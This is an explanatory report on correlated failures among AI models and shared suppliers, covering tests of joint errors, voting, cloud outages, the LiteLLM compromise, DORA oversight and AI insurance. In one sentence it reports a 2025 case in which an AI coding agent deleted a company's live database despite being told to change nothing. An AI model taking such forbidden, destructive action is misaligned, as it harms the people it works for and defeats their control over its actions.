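A Gaussian copula based on the average correlation between pairs of models predicted that all the models would be wrong together on 0.11% and 0.50% of questions, much lower than the actual rates. Chen considers both predictions too low because they use the correlation between failures instead of the correlation between hidden scores, but the corrected copula also underestimated the rate on the mathematics problems.

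Even a customer of all nine provider families would have had no right answer to the 16 mixed questions. Chen reports that the gap between the predicted and observed rates remained when only one model per provider family was included. The all-wrong rate could not have fallen, because removing models from a group cannot reduce the number of questions that all the remaining models miss. Across all 480 mixed questions, errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families, which also suggests that changing provider makes a modest difference.

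Some of the 16 questions may have faulty answer keys. Faulty keys are less likely in Chen's competitive programming test, which included only problems whose published solution passed the same automatic checks as the models' programs. On 5 of the 63 problems (7.9%), all 18 models failed.

How often every model is wrong also depends on the form of the question. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. Chen then removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers, and all 18 were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results (12.7%). Five language models graded these answers by majority vote. The rate was 3.8% under the most lenient grading rule and 24% under the strictest. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will usually choose the right answer even if none knows it, so multiple-choice tests can hide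 failures that all the models share.

### Why routing and voting fall short of the ceiling

A perfect router would pick the right model for each question. Chen built four real routers for the mixed questions. The best scored 90.6% on new questions, compared with 90.1% for the best single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another router, GPT-5 mini read each question and a summary of every model's strengths, then chose the same model every time. The wording of a question apparently gives little sign of which model will get it right, at least among general-purpose models.

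Voting could even lower accuracy, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one that is right. Chen tried all 455 trios of the 15 models, and on average the majority was 2 points less accurate than the trio's best member on the mixed questions and 10 points less on the harder ones. But three different models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the single best model by about 2.7 points. The bank should therefore first look for a second and third tool about as accurate as its first, and then consider how different they are.

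Before paying for a second system, a firm can use its own past cases to calculate the most mistakes that adding it could correct. Suppose the bank runs two tools on 500 old applications whose outcomes it knows. If the better tool gets 45 wrong and the other tool gets 35 of those wrong too, choosing between their answers can correct at most 10 of the 45 mistakes.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

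Shared mistakes also limited voting in a test closer to professional work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models without internet access 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The researchers did not give a chance level for comparison. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time, but some wrong answers are much more tempting than others.

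A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively produce the right answers but that no vote can recover them.

The 98.4% is weaker evidence than it looks, because if 15 people who knew no law each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on about 98.7% of the questions. Even the weakest model scored 57.7%, far above the 25% expected from guessing, but a model can still pick the right option on a particular question by chance. The same figure would be even weaker evidence for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, because a random guess would be right half the time.

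All or nearly all the models missed a few questions, for various reasons. At least one question depended on a document that the researchers had not supplied, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a contested point of legal doctrine. Only one model was right about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, which the researchers think was too recent to be in the models' training data. That failure resembles a real shared weakness, because models from many providers lacked the same fact.

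In this test and the three programming experiments, voting beat the average system but not the best one:

| Experiment | Average single system | Majority vote | Best single system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 700 failures per million inputs | 40 (three programs) | 0 |
| Ron and colleagues | 387 failures per million inputs | 131 (three programs) | 0 |
| Nogueira and colleagues | 0.88 reliability | 0.91 (five programs) | 0.98 |
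| Manrique and colleagues | 75% of answers right | 84% (15 models) | 91% |

The comparison with the best system is a little unfair to voting, because the researchers used the same results to identify the best system and to compare it with the vote. All the programs in the first two experiments had passed 200 tests, but those tests could not show which ones would go on to pass a million. On the Colombian questions, the models in second, third and fourth place were too close to rank reliably. A vote is most useful to a buyer who has several good systems and cannot tell which is best. A buyer who can find out would usually do better to use the best one and keep another for outages.

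### Measures that do not need another model

A second provider protects a firm against an outage at the first, as long as the two share no critical component. If the firm also compares their answers, it can catch mistakes that only one of them makes. To catch mistakes that both make, which are the main subject of the Zurich and St. Gallen report, the firm needs information or judgement from somewhere other than the models.

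Records are one such source. In the Colombian study's written answers, only about half of the legal provisions that the models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong provision or did not exist. A search of the statute book would expose an invented article however many models cited it, though it would not show that a real article was irrelevant. The bank could check the salary on a payslip against the payments into the applicant's account, but it could not have learned from any record that interest rates were about to rise. Ghanem argues that the weakness of such checks is that they detect only the kinds of error that someone designed them to find.

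Giving a model access to records is different from checking its answers against them. Manrique and colleagues cite American research that found commercial legal tools were wrong 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up sources before answering.

People can also provide independent judgement, but they can lose that independence. Ghanem describes an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more confident that it was secure. Other research found that both experts and beginners stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Reviewers relied on the machine less when they had to form their own opinion before seeing its answer. A loan officer should therefore rate an application before reading the tool's recommendation. This takes longer than approving a finished recommendation, and Ghanem does not measure how many shared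 mistakes it would catch compared with a second model.

The bank could reserve this effort for applications on which two tools disagree. Suppose each tool is wrong on 10% of applications and both are wrong on 4%. They will disagree on 12%. If staff decide all of those correctly, the error rate falls from 10% to 4%, and nobody has to review the other 88%. The remaining errors are the applications that both tools get wrong, which staff don't review because the tools agree.

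Engineers have long used disagreement between two programs as a signal to stop relying on both, which doesn't require knowing which one is right. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew could land safely using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

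These designs depend on a safe way to carry on without the software. The bank has one for new loans because it can delay a decision until an employee is free, but a card payment processor cannot hold every transaction until the next morning. Manual work also gets harder to resume as the automation improves. Staff lose practice, and Ghanem cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's point from the 1980s that the rare cases in which people must take over from a reliable machine are often the difficult ones.

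Where people cannot step in quickly enough, Ghanem recommends letting a system act alone only when someone can reverse what it does. In 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database despite being told to change nothing, and the data was restored from a backup. The bank could restore a customer's file the same way, but recovering money that a borrower had already spent would be much harder.

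## The record of outages and other shared failures

Companies often publish detailed accounts of their outages, so failures that stop many organisations at once are fairly easy to study. The best-documented cases involve concentration. The clearest evidence of correlation in deployed systems comes from researchers' tests of commercial products, and it involves no known financial loss.

| Case | What the affected systems shared | Type |
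|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | One company's security software | Concentration, without AI |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | One region of a cloud | Concentration |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | One company's network | Concentration |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | One piece of open-source software | Concentration |
| Nine commercial AI systems, 2020–2022 | No known supplier | Probably correlation |

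### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, a program that protects computers against malicious software. Windows machines that received the update crashed. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* (2024) reports Microsoft's estimate that the 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was disproportionately large because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

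Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct losses from the CrowdStrike outage for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. The average loss was $44 million per company, ranging from $6 million in manufacturing to $143 million for airlines. Since $5.4 billion divided by $44 million is about 120, the average seems to cover only the companies that the outage hit.

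Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, expected cyber policies to cover only 10–20% of this loss. Large companies bear the first part of any loss themselves, and many had policies with low limits. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) adds that cover for lost business usually begins after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours. CrowdStrike issued a fix quickly, so many companies could restore their systems before their cover began.

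Early estimates of the insured loss ranged from $270 million, by the insurer Coalition (Carrier Management, 2024), to $1.5 billion, by CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk. CyberCube thought the outage could be the largest single loss in about 20 years of cyber insurance, but its highest estimate was only about 10% of a year's cyber premiums and far below the extreme scenarios that the industry models. A year later, industry sources quoted in Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* described the financial impact as negligible but called the outage a "close call".

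Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) reports that the CrowdStrike outage hit every airline in the Fortune 500. An insurer that covered several of these airlines had spread its risk across companies but not across security suppliers. Parametrix suggests that insurers should also cover industries that rely on different providers.

The CrowdStrike outage, which the Zurich and St. Gallen study cites as a precedent, is poor evidence that separate suppliers fail together. The faulty update did not reach computers that ran only a competitor's product, so a second supplier would have given real protection. The insured loss was small partly because the failure was obvious and CrowdStrike could fix it quickly, whereas a correlated AI error may go unnoticed and take longer to fix.

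### Outages underneath several AI services

Late on 19 October 2025, a database service in the Northern Virginia data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS) became unreachable. Customers had various problems for about fourteen and a half hours. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT and Perplexity among the services users could not reach, and Amazon's own assistant, Alexa+, also had trouble. These AI products come from three companies, so a firm that kept Perplexity as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both.

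AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to the software that updates the database's internet address. AWS runs three copies of this software in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails. One copy was running unusually slowly and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. A second copy, which was clearing out old sets, then deleted that old set. This left the database with no address, and engineers had to repair the record by hand. Running the copies in separate locations could not prevent this, because the defect was in how they worked together.

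The engineers restored the address in under three hours, but other services that depended on the database took much longer to recover. Customers had trouble starting new virtual servers until the following afternoon, although servers that were already running kept working. A bank might therefore have been able to switch to a second loan tool already running in Northern Virginia, but it probably could not have started a new one there during the outage.

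A backup in another region was safer, because customers could still reach copies of their data stored elsewhere. But some customers of Redshift, an AWS data analysis service, could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half. A defect made Redshift look up user groups in Northern Virginia wherever the customer was. A supplier questionnaire would probably not have revealed this dependency, since AWS itself regards it as a mistake.

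The failure of the AWS support site also shows why wrong output is harder to handle than no output. The site switched to another region as planned, and it could bypass its account system if that system failed to respond. But the account system responded with invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate customers.

On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare made many websites unreachable. Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, reports that most traffic was flowing again after about three hours and all systems were working after just under six.

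A change to a database's permissions caused the outage by making the database produce duplicate entries in a file that Cloudflare sends to all its machines. The file lists the features that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a visitor is a person or a bot. It normally had about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200, and the software crashed.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of this software to a new one, and the same file caused an outage for customers on the new version and wrong output for those on the old one. The new version returned error pages. The old version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away large numbers of genuine visitors.

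Prince does not name the customers or estimate their losses. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on independent monitoring, confirms a global outage that affected multiple internet services. The outage shows that a network many companies share can fail, but the AWS outage is stronger evidence that AI providers have gone down together. Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December, which lasted about 25 minutes and also followed a configuration change (Cloudflare, 2025).

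AWS promises a public report after any event that broadly and significantly affects its customers. In July 2026, the October outage was still the most recent event on AWS's list of these reports. The worst shared failure of an AI component in early 2026 was an attack on a much smaller supplier than AWS.

### LiteLLM and its users

LiteLLM is free software that lets an application reach models from many providers through one connection. A company might adopt it to switch providers easily. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of it that contained code for stealing passwords and access keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) suggests that the attack began with an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security tool that LiteLLM's developers used.

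The developers say the harmful versions were available for about 40 minutes, but an alert from NHS Digital (2026) gives times almost three hours apart. Customers were safe if they used LiteLLM's own cloud service or its official packaged version, or if they had not upgraded that day. Some companies could still have installed a harmful version without knowing it, because other AI software included LiteLLM as a component.

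One victim was Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to help produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether its training data had been exposed. A hacking group claimed to have taken more than four terabytes of data, but Mercor did not confirm this.

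A buyer might not look for this kind of concentration. A bank that used LiteLLM to switch between two providers would have had a backup if one of them went down, but the theft of its access keys could have exposed its accounts with both.

A common supplier like Mercor could also cause different developers' models to make the same errors. If the same experts prepared material for three competing developers and made the same mistake each time, all three models might learn it. The mistake would remain in the models even if the developers later stopped using Mercor. Nothing in the accounts of the breach suggests that this has happened.

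### Separate systems that failed on the same cases

To find correlated failures, researchers need to compare how different systems handle the same case. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compares nine commercial AI systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++. Three recognised spoken commands, three judged emotions from faces and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. The data came from an earlier audit that ran the systems on eleven standard test sets each year from 2020 to 2022.

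On every test set, all three systems were wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. The independent rate is the product of the three error rates. The table gives one test set for each task.

| Task and test set | Error rates of the three systems | All wrong if independent | All wrong in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
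| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Positive or negative text (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

On the last of these test sets, the best system was wrong on 11% of the texts, and on more than half of those, both competitors were wrong too. Even a customer who bought all three systems and always knew which one to believe could have corrected only about 40% of the best system's mistakes.

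Improvements to a single system did little to reduce the errors that every system made. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system became 2.5 percentage points more accurate on the same texts. It corrected 78 mistakes that both competitors also made, but made 78 new mistakes on other texts that both competitors got wrong. Across all the improvements in the audit, both other systems also failed on only about 10% of the corrected cases, although they both failed on 27% of the cases available to correct.

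Some cases may be harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. For this to explain the results, about a quarter of the cases would need to be roughly three and a half times as hard as average, which Toups and colleagues consider rather extreme. Joint failures were more common on faces whose emotions people disagreed about, but all three systems also failed on some faces that nearly everyone labelled the same way.

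The researchers could not test whether the systems shared training data or components, because the companies disclose so little about them. The case looks like correlation, but if the systems share an undisclosed component, part of it is concentration. The tests also used standard data instead of real customers' cases, so they measured errors and not losses. The products tested are now old. Tests by Kim and colleagues and by Tieman and Markou cover later models, but they do not measure losses either.

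Toups and colleagues also compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions. The doctors' mistakes coincided even more than the models' did. On lesions that both doctors got right, the two models failed together about as often as they would if their errors were independent. The models' excess joint failures were on lesions that both doctors also got wrong. Human review may therefore be weakest on the cases where a second model is also least useful, although two doctors are too few to establish this.

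The results also differed by skin colour. On the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independence would predict, and on the lightest skin, 1.5 points less often. The doctors' joint failures did not differ significantly by skin colour. An average correlation for all patients would have hidden this difference, just as an average for all borrowers could hide a group that every lender's tool misjudges.

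### Why no large loss has come to light

Neither the companies' incident reports nor the press accounts of the Zurich and St. Gallen study describe a large insured loss from separate AI systems making the same mistake. In June 2026, the insurance broker Willis found that AI was not yet causing cyber claims on its own, though it was making existing threats worse, according to Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026).

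The risk may have been small so far. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said in autumn 2026 that most uses of AI in finance still involved limited autonomy (*Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Employees can therefore still catch some shared mistakes before they cause losses.

Alternatively, losses may have occurred without anyone connecting them. Toups and colleagues note that a company usually cannot see other companies' decisions, and that no company is responsible for failures across all of them. The Willis finding is limited reassurance because it concerns cyber insurance, and firms may claim for wrong decisions under liability policies instead.

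How much the lack of known cases should count depends on how likely people would be to notice one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a correlated AI failure has already caused a large loss. Hearing of no such loss should lower that estimate to about 9% if a loss had a 90% chance of becoming known, but only to about 47% if it had a 10% chance.

A sudden loss on the scale of CrowdStrike would be very hard to miss, so separate AI systems have probably not caused one yet. If one did occur, investigators might take some time to identify AI as the cause. Smaller losses spread over several years and many firms would be easier to miss. The twenty lenders with ten extra complaints each could exist today without anyone knowing, so the absence of reports is only weak evidence that such losses haven't happened.

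Simultaneous failures can also lead investigators to see a link that isn't there. During the November outage, Cloudflare's status page went down too, although it ran on other companies' equipment and did not depend on Cloudflare. Some engineers therefore suspected an attack on both, but Prince says it was a coincidence. If two loan tools begin to fail in the same month, an investigator has to rule out both chance and a hidden common supplier before calling the failures correlated.

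Toups and colleagues' method would be difficult to apply to ordinary business records. It needs a table with a row for each case and a column for each system, showing which systems got the case wrong. In lending, most applicants approach only one or two lenders, so most of the table would be empty. Lenders also rarely learn whether someone they refused would have repaid. Someone with access to many lenders' tools could fill in the missing decisions by giving every tool the same past applications, but only for loans whose outcomes are known.

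### What supervisors do about shared suppliers

Financial supervisors can collect information from many firms, and they have used this power mainly to find common suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage their technology risks, test their resilience, report incidents and keep a register of their technology contracts. European supervisors used these registers to choose the first critical providers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

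European regulators named 19 companies as critical providers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) explains that the criteria include how important a provider is to the financial system, whether it supports essential work and whether customers have suitable alternatives. Supervisors can demand information from a critical provider, inspect it, issue recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose financial penalties. The banks and insurers that use the provider remain responsible for their own risks.

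The list came out on 18 November 2025, the day of the Cloudflare outage. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) cited the outage as a sign of how much financial firms depend on their suppliers' suppliers. It argued that some unlisted companies could also meet the criteria, and that supervisors might reach them by examining how the listed companies choose subcontractors. Supervisors will update the list every year.

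The first annual report on incidents under DORA, published in June 2026, supports the concern about suppliers. It found that outside companies caused a third of technology failures (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Incident reports are less likely to reveal correlated errors than outages, because a bank might have nothing to report if a loan tool ran normally but gave bad ratings.

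Britain has a similar regime, in which the Treasury chooses the critical suppliers and three financial regulators oversee them. Oversight of the first four (AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle) began on 13 July 2026. The Financial Conduct Authority's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) justifies the regime on the grounds that many firms use the same providers. Nikhil Rathi, the authority's head, warned that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system".

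Companies that mainly develop AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are on neither list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, European officials said these developers would probably meet the DORA criteria in future. Marc Andries, a senior official responsible for DORA oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework, but the officials gave no timetable.

Adding these developers would address concentration directly. If thousands of banks and software companies depend on one model, supervisors could check how its developer tests updates and how quickly it can restore service. But two developers can each run a reliable service while their models misjudge the same borrowers. Lagarde has warned that firms with similar AI models could react in the same way, and a register of contracts would not show how similar those models are.

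One of the DORA criteria, whether a suitable alternative exists, could mislead supervisors. If a bank can replace one developer's model with another's within a day, the first developer looks less critical. That is sensible for outages. For wrong output, the second model is a suitable alternative only if it gets different cases wrong, and supervisors cannot tell whether it does from the number of competitors.

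A supervisor of several AI developers could compare their models on the same difficult cases, much as Toups and colleagues did. DORA's powers to request information and investigate might allow this, though they are currently used to examine the resilience of individual suppliers. The British regime seems less suited, because its regulators oversee only the resilience of the services that suppliers provide to financial firms.

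## Evidence from insurance contracts and surveys

Insurers who expect AI systems to fail together have good reason to cap their total payout for a single event, ask customers which models they use, or refuse cover. Their contracts can therefore be evidence of what they expect, although those expectations may be wrong.

Affirmative cover specifies the AI losses a policy pays for, such as a lawsuit over something a model made up, and an exclusion specifies those it doesn't. If a policy has neither, the insurer has silent AI exposure. Suppose the bank has an old liability policy that covers errors in its services, and an applicant sues over a refusal that the loan tool recommended. The bank will call the refusal an error in its services. The insurer may answer that it never agreed to cover a model's recommendations, and it didn't charge a premium for that risk.

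Insurers had the same trouble with cyberattacks. In 2017, the NotPetya malware caused losses under policies that did not mention cyberattacks. Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers sell cover, later made its members state whether each policy covered such attacks. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, describes a similar move for AI, but insurers are changing each kind of policy separately, so a customer with several policies could find that none covers a particular loss.

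Silent exposure also hides accumulation, since an insurer that doesn't know it covers AI has no reason to count the customers who use the same model. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) warns of unmodelled risk concentrated around a few model providers. The size of the silent exposure is uncertain. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). But AIUC itself insures AI agents, and some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign (PYMNTS, *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*).

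### A map of 55 threats and 26 products

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products that were on sale or in preparation in May 2026. The threats include invented output, stolen data and hidden instructions in documents. Fourteen of the products offer AI cover, six are older kinds of policy such as cyber insurance, and six are exclusions.

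Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations, using insurers' public material, regulatory filings and the trade press. They used language models to help find sources, but not to decide the codes. If the three still disagreed after discussion, they chose the more cautious code.

| Code | Combinations | Share of combinations with a public position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative cover | 243 | 52.7% |
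| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not applicable | 969 | – |

These codes reflect what insurers advertise, and the contracts may cover less. Leung and colleagues therefore treat the 52.7% as an upper bound. The percentages also depend on which products the researchers chose, and each product counts equally no matter how many companies have bought it.

A companion study found little relation between this cover and recorded incidents. Only three products cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Seven cover model drift, in which a model gets worse because conditions have changed since its training, but none of 3,054 publicly documented incidents involved it. Drift could still be common, because it is hard to notice. If the loan tools misjudged borrowers after interest rates rose, that would be drift, and it might never appear on a public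 list of incidents.

Leung and colleagues sort the threats into four tiers:

1. Losses that several insurers openly cover, such as those from invented output or drift.
2. Silent exposures, such as losses from AI tools that employees use without permission.
3. Losses that some insurers exclude by choice, although others may cover them.
4. Losses outside conventional private insurance.

The fourth tier contains three different cases: agents whose design makes data theft easy, companies that lie about their use of AI, and dependence on a few foundation models. The first remedy for the agents is better design, and insurers have long refused to cover deliberate lies. The researchers consider only the dependence on a few models a new problem for insurance.

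They give three reasons for putting it at the edge of insurability. Customers of a failed model would all claim at once, so their losses would not be independent. The possible loss has no clear ceiling, because the number of customers keeps growing. A premium that reflected the worst case would be more than buyers would pay. None of the 26 products publicly offers cover for such a build-up of claims.

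This finding is about concentration, but correlation would also affect the first tier, where the study treats losses from invented output and drift as independent across customers. If loan tools from different providers misjudge the same borrowers, drift will lead banks that share no model to file claims at the same time. The problem would then extend to losses that insurers already cover.

Correlation would also weaken some of the remedies. Leung and colleagues consider six, including using several model providers and issuing a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. For AI, the bond would pay out after an event such as an outage or the withdrawal of a model. But several models could make unnoticed errors about the same borrowers without either event happening.

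### Berliner's criteria and what buyers want

The study's tests of insurability come from a 1982 book by Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re. Jia, Eling and Wang applied all nine of Berliner's criteria to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, an October 2025 report written for the Geneva Association, whose members are chief executives of insurance companies.

| Criterion | What insurance needs | The difficulty with generative AI |
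|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance, with some predictability | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum loss | Insurers can afford the worst case | One fault could disrupt many services |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | Fines and damage to reputation could make claims large |
| Frequency | There are enough similar losses to estimate a rate | Uses vary widely and records are short |
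| Information | The insurer knows nearly as much as the customer | Insurers struggle to check a customer's AI and its controls |
| Premium | The price covers the cost and buyers can afford it | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
| Coverage limit | Buyers accept the most that the policy will pay | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | AI can produce harmful or biased content |
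| Law | The cover is legal and the rules are clear | Copyright and liability law are still changing |

Jia and colleagues accept that these ratings are subjective, and place all the most serious problems among the first five criteria. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, counts three criteria that generative AI violates, five that it strains and one that it meets. The paper always lists maximum loss and information as violations, but gives the third as frequency in one place and average loss in another.

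The list has no separate entry for independence, but Jia and colleagues say that AI losses are more correlated than traditional ones and can affect several kinds of insurance at once. They give no estimate. Their assessment is not entirely separate from the Zurich and St. Gallen report, because Eling heads an insurance institute at the University of St. Gallen.

In February 2025, the Geneva Association also surveyed 600 people who make or influence their companies' insurance decisions, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. More than 90% saw a need for cover against generative AI risks. More than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more than their organisation's current insurance costs to get it.

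Jia and colleagues call this willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution. Respondents could say yes without committing to buy, and the survey included only companies that already used generative AI and bought insurance. A survey by the insurers Munich Re and ERGO found less demand, with 63% of respondents wanting AI insurance, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. Only 57% of that sample had adopted AI, which may explain part of the gap.

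More than 60% of the medium and large companies in the Geneva survey believed that their existing insurance already covered generative AI. Some may be relying on silent cover that an insurer would dispute. Demand for cover was higher among companies that had suffered severe AI failures, but not necessarily among those with frequent small failures. Buyers therefore seem most interested in protection against large losses, which insurers are most reluctant to cover. If the companies with the riskiest AI are the most eager to buy, an insurer that can't distinguish them from safer companies will charge too little.

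The survey is good evidence that companies are worried, but it doesn't show whether their losses would coincide. A company can want insurance against a failure that would affect nobody else.

### Who excludes AI and who covers it

CSIS reports that more than 60 American property and liability insurance groups have filed to exclude AI losses, and that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April 2026. Those filing include AIG, Chubb, Travelers and W. R. Berkley. Most filings use standard wording that became available in January 2026. Berkley's broader wording removes cover for any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a bank could lose its cover if a rejected applicant's lawyer merely alleged that AI played a part in the refusal.

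Insurers can choose not to use an approved exclusion, however. AIG has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed, so the number of filings may overstate how many customers have lost cover so far.

CSIS also cites a table from the Geneva Association's report that compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of insurance and marks about 80% of the combinations as excluded. The table is weak evidence of a retreat because it draws on work that the insurance broker Aon published in 2023, and many of the combinations would be excluded even if AI were not involved. For instance, nobody expects employment insurance to cover patent infringement.

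Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead of adding exclusions, according to the Reuters report of August 2026, which drew on analysts and eight executives. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), which carries the report, names MSIG, QBE and Beazley among the insurers reviewing their policies. QBE still covers a conventional cyber loss if AI contributed to it. Coverage is harder to determine when a company deliberately lets an agent into its network and the agent then exposes data, because there may be no attacker and no unauthorised access.

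In April, the Financial Times reported that QBE and Beazley had drafted tighter limits on some AI-related claims. According to Life Insurance International, QBE's draft included a lower limit for losses when criminals break into a company's language model and use it at the company's expense. Assured (2026) replied that the main policy still covered conventional cyber losses, and that it knew of no cyber claim denied because of AI. Both accounts can be true, because a policy can limit one unusual kind of loss and still cover ordinary attacks in full. But insurers and brokers that sell cyber policies have a reason to reassure customers.

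Few of these changes show that insurers expect losses to arrive together. AIG's filing describes generative AI as a wide-ranging technology that will probably lead to more claims, which would worry an insurer even if every claim were independent. The clearest sign in the Reuters report is that some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model or platform causes losses at many organisations. Such an exclusion would address concentration but could leave correlated failures across separate providers fully covered.

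Several companies sell affirmative cover. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* describes Armilla and Testudo. CSIS and Leung et al. discuss a wider group.

| Seller | What it covers | How it limits its risk |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs worse than its supplier guaranteed | A limit for each guarantee, prices that rise with use, and regular reporting |
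| Armilla | Errors, invented output and poor performance | Up to $25 million per customer, with continuing checks on the model |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer, with certification and quarterly tests |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | A policy that pays only for claims made while it is in force |
| AXA XL | Contaminated training data, breaches of usage rights and some regulatory violations | Cover only for companies that develop or run their own models |

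Most of these controls apply to one customer at a time. Leung and colleagues point out that Munich Re's regular reporting could reveal a cluster of failures as it develops, but their account relies on public material, not the contracts.

Armilla and the reinsurance broker Lockton Re recommend assessing each AI model separately. Carrier Management reports that the insurer would record each model's industry, use and version, and any foundation model it is built on. These records would help the insurer limit its concentration of risk, but they would not reveal mistakes that different models share.

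Checking each model's quality could make this worse. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. An insurer that insured only the most accurate loan tools would probably receive fewer claims, but a larger share of them might come at once.

### The brokers' warnings

Some of the strongest warnings come from reinsurance brokers, which arrange cover for insurers. Guy Carpenter's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes four ways AI could cause cyber losses to build up, including faults in the AI software supply chain and the growing use of AI in security work.

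Lockton Re and Armilla published their report, *Ready or Not*, in February 2026. Si (2026), in *AI-related systemic risks a challenge for insurance industry*, quotes its warning that spreading policies across countries and industries is not enough when customers use "functionally near-identical systems with common vulnerabilities". Lockton Re's argument is close to Zurich's, since it lists correlated model behaviour as a concern alongside shared infrastructure and common foundation models. But the passage Si quotes is about nearly identical systems, and joint failure is easier to believe in those than in competing products.

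Gallagher Re, another reinsurance broker, followed in March with *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, produced with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo. Bolivar writes in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that the report's main concern is flaws in widely used models that lead to simultaneous claims across industries and countries. This concern, again, is mostly about concentration.

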